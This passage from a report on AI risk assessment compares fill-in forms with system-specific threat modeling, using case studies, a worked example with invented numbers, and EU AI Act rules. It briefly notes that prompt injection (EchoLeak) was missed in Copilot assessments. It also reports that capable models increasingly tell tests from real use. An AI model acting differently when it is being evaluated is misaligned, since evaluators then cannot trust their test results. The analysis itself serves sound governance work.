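Testing a system where people will use it has a stronger record. It revealed the bias against women in Amsterdam's system, the sepsis model's poor accuracy at Michigan and the data that Copilot sent to Microsoft. But the results can still mislead. OpenAI tried the GPT-4o update on real users but mainly measured whether they liked it, and a million miles of driving on real streets gave Cruise little information about rare accidents. Such tests are best at finding fairly common failures that testers have chosen to measure. Laboratory tests of the most capable models have a further weakness, because Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

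What happened after a problem was discovered depended on who had the power to act. Amsterdam ended its project, the Dutch negotiators got Microsoft to reduce the risks, and New York's managers tracked the work until staff had put the defences in place. OpenAI's testers were uneasy about a release but couldn't stop it, and many hospitals kept using the old sepsis model for years after the Michigan study.

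Amsterdam, the Dutch negotiators and New York all had a specific assessment, evidence from the real system and somebody who could act on it. The last two factors look more important than specificity, but the cases show only that specificity isn't enough, not that it is unimportant. It probably helps most by making it clear what to test.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

Successful assessments rarely leave a public trace, so the table can show how assessments go wrong, but not how often.

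Hindsight also makes the misses look more obvious than they were. Prompt injection seems an essential entry in any Copilot assessment after EchoLeak, but in 2024 it was one of many possible dangers, and a team that investigated all of them might never have finished. This excuse is weaker for documents written after the attack became public, such as the Danish one.

The table has only 16 rows, and they aren't a random sample. The possible explanations also tend to occur together. An organisation that pays for tests on its own system probably has better staff and more attentive managers, so it's hard to tell whether the tests, the staff or the managers made the difference. The "kind of miss" column also depends on judgment, and another reader might classify several rows differently.

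The cases are also judged against different standards. The Copilot documents are compared with a real attack, the three threat modeling methods with a general list, and New York's work with the city's own logs. A form might have done better or worse than those three methods on the same tool.

Only a direct trial could settle this, and nobody seems to have published one testing both methods on the same AI systems with known faults. *RiskLens* (2026) evaluates a tool that suggests relevant past incidents, but its study of 21 participants examines how the tool affects their approach to risk and how good its suggestions are. The classroom study compared three forms with each other, using fictional products.

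### Two hundred systems and 2,400 hours

This example uses invented numbers to compare ways for an organisation to divide its time between forms and threat models. The organisation has 200 AI systems, 10 of which have a serious hidden fault, and 2,400 staff hours for assessments. A form takes 4 hours and finds 20% of faults, while a threat model takes 80 hours and finds 70%.

If the organisation uses all 2,400 hours on threat models, it can do 30. If it picks the 30 systems at random, it can expect 1.5 of them to be faulty and will find about one fault. Alternatively, it can complete a form for every system, which takes 800 hours, and use the other 1,600 hours on threat models for the 20 systems with the highest risk scores.

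| Plan | Faulty systems that get a threat model | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| 30 threat models on random systems | 1.5 | About 1 |
| Forms for all and 20 threat models, with a good ranking | 6 | About 5.4 |
| The same, with a ranking no better than chance | 1 | About 2.6 |
| The same, and the forms find no faults themselves | 1 | 0.7 |

With the good ranking, six of the ten faulty systems get both a form and a threat model. Forms miss 80% of faults and threat models miss 30%, so if they miss faults independently, both will miss a given fault 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of the time. Together they find 76% of the six faults, or about 4.6 on average, and the forms find another 0.8 among the remaining four systems.

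The 800 hours spent on forms can be worthwhile if the forms reveal faults or help pick the right systems for threat modeling, and they don't have to do either very well. If the forms rank systems no better than chance, the mixed plan beats threat modeling 30 randomly chosen systems as long as the forms reveal about 4% of the faults. If the forms reveal no faults, their ranking needs to place two of the faulty systems in the top 20, compared with the one expected by chance.

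A ranking can also be worse than chance. Canada's rule that an unknown answer gets the lowest score could have this effect if staff understand the faulty systems least. All ten faulty systems could then fall outside the top 20. If the forms also found nothing, the organisation would spend 2,400 hours and find no faults.

If it only examined the high scorers, it wouldn't notice this either. To check the ranking, it could use 4 of its 20 threat models on systems drawn at random from the rest. If the six faulty systems are spread evenly through the top 20, it would then find about 0.6 fewer faults on average. Four systems are too few to prove much in one year, but the results would accumulate.

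The time threat modeling takes matters as much as the ranking. Suppose AI-written drafts reduced the work to 12 hours per system without lowering its quality. The organisation could then complete a threat model for all 200 systems and find 7 faults, more than under any plan in the table. However, none of these plans includes time for repairs, and unfixed faults can still cause harm.

The true values of the 20% and 70% figures are unknown. Researchers could measure them by planting one fault in each of a set of test systems and randomly assigning each system to a form or a threat model. If the difference were as large as in the example, about 15 faulty systems per method would usually be enough to detect it. The 15 threat models would take 1,200 hours of work, which a government could easily staff. If the true figures were 20% and 40%, the trial would need about 80 faulty systems per method.

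### How current rules mix the two

Older industries already combine fixed rules with analysis of particular systems. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of how likely other accidents are. The comparison shows that this combination is normal, but not that it made these industries safer. Touzet and colleagues also argue that safety cases and tests of a model's abilities can't replace scenarios that trace each step from a hazard to the resulting harm.

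The EU's AI Act puts some system-specific analysis inside a form. Its fundamental rights impact assessment applies to certain high-risk systems, and the duty falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Under Article 27, reproduced in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, they must describe:

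- the work in which they will use the system
- how long and how often they will use it
- the groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how people will oversee the system
- what they will do if the harm occurs, including how they will handle complaints.

These headings are the same for everybody, but most of them need answers about a particular system in a particular setting. A good answer about the risks could amount to a small threat model. However, Article 27 doesn't require a test, and organisations must take the supplier's information into account, so many answers could rest on supplier claims that the organisation hasn't checked. Organisations must send the completed form to a regulator, but the article doesn't require them to wait for approval.

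The questionnaire is still a draft, and the European Commission is taking comments on it until 15 January 2027. Organisations must use the final version, which will also be available as an online tool, from December 2027. European Union amendments that took effect in July 2026 let organisations refer to relevant parts of their DPIA instead of repeating them. This saves work, but both documents could then rely on the same mistake, such as an outdated account of a supplier's defences like the one in the Danish Copilot assessment.

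The amendments also deal with the kind of missing data that hampered South Wales Police's bias check, although EU law no longer applies in Britain. Organisations covered by the AI Act may now use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias if strictly necessary, and must delete it afterwards.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models separates standard forms from threat modeling. One chapter includes a Model Documentation Form with standard fields, such as how the developer trained the model. Another, the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), covers models that could cause harm on a very large scale and is closer to threat modeling. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, developers who sign the code commit to identifying each risk of such harm, writing scenarios for it, testing the model, and modeling and estimating the risk.

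The code also addresses threats that nobody is responsible for. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), developers must decide who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks these risks, and give those people enough staff, money and information. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer can show that the model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

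But the safety chapter covers models, not the systems that other companies build with them. A developer could follow the code fully, and an employer could still connect the model to confidential email without any assessment.

Developers must comply with the law, but signing the code is optional because they can show compliance in other ways. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the July changes didn't suspend the duties for general-purpose models. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

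ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, is less demanding because it contains guidance rather than requirements, so an organisation can't strictly fail it. It covers when and how to assess an AI system's effects on people and society, and includes an example template. European standards bodies are also writing prEN 18228, an AI risk management standard that does set requirements. By February 2026 the draft had gone to the Commission but not yet to public consultation, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

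### Arguments over a common form

The best argument for a common form is that many organisations have nothing like it. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) held 38 interviews with AI developers, organisations that use AI, and experts for *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025). None of the developers or users assessed risks to people's rights in a structured way. Nobody who worked on AI for education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. Some interviewees asked for templates. A form that listed these rights would at least make people consider them. The interviews ended in early 2025, well before the legal duty applies, so practice may have improved.

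Common forms also take little effort to share and are easier to compare. A regulator with 500 assessments can look up the same answer in each one and investigate any unusual answers. If every organisation designed its own form, officials would first have to find the relevant facts, as buyers must with Hugging Face's cards. The effort depends on the form, though, and the *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, which combines a DPIA with a fundamental rights assessment, is 64 pages long.

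How a form combines its answers affects what a regulator can compare. For example, Canada's total can hide a high score in one area. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for EU-funded researchers that rates likelihood and severity separately for each right, on four levels, without numeric scores or averages. A small risk to privacy therefore can't offset a grave risk to liberty. However, the organisation with 200 systems would find it harder to choose its top 20 with this method.

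The strongest objection to a common form is that everyone who uses it can repeat its omissions. If 500 organisations use one form that leaves out prompt injection, they may all miss it, whereas some might catch it if each wrote its own form. In a 2025 statement, ENNHRI, a network of European human rights institutions, welcomed the plan for an EU template and asked for public consultation on it. Consultation could reveal some gaps before the template is in use.

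Khlaaf objects that even a complete list of harms doesn't show how a harm applies to a particular system, how likely it is, or how to look for it. For example, Kumar, who discusses AI governance with privacy and security teams, reports in *The FRIA is coming* that teams can usually describe the model, the supplier and the legal duties, but are much less sure what the system can access once they connect it to the company's email and files. This is an impression from conversations, not a survey, but it fits the Copilot cases. A form could ask "Which data can this system read, and who can write to it?", but only somebody who has looked at the connections could answer.

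Templates for threat scenarios carry a similar risk. The *Safety Security Framework* is a fill-in document for AI developers who follow the EU code, with example wording for risk scenarios, tests and safeguards. It could save a small developer weeks of work. But if developers leave the examples unchanged, as many did with the default text on Hugging Face, their frameworks could end up nearly identical.

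As in Canada, some systems may never be assessed with the compulsory form. Under the AI Act, developers can decide that a system in a high-risk area doesn't count as high-risk, for example because it performs only a preparatory task. People interviewed by FRA sometimes disagreed about how to classify the same system. FRA concludes that self-assessment works only alongside oversight by independent bodies with enough money and expertise.

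The Commission has also invited organisations to try the draft questionnaire on one of their own systems. This should show which questions confuse people and how long the form takes. It won't show what share of faults the form finds, because nobody knows which faults those systems have. To measure that, the Commission could give some of the volunteers a test system with a planted fault.
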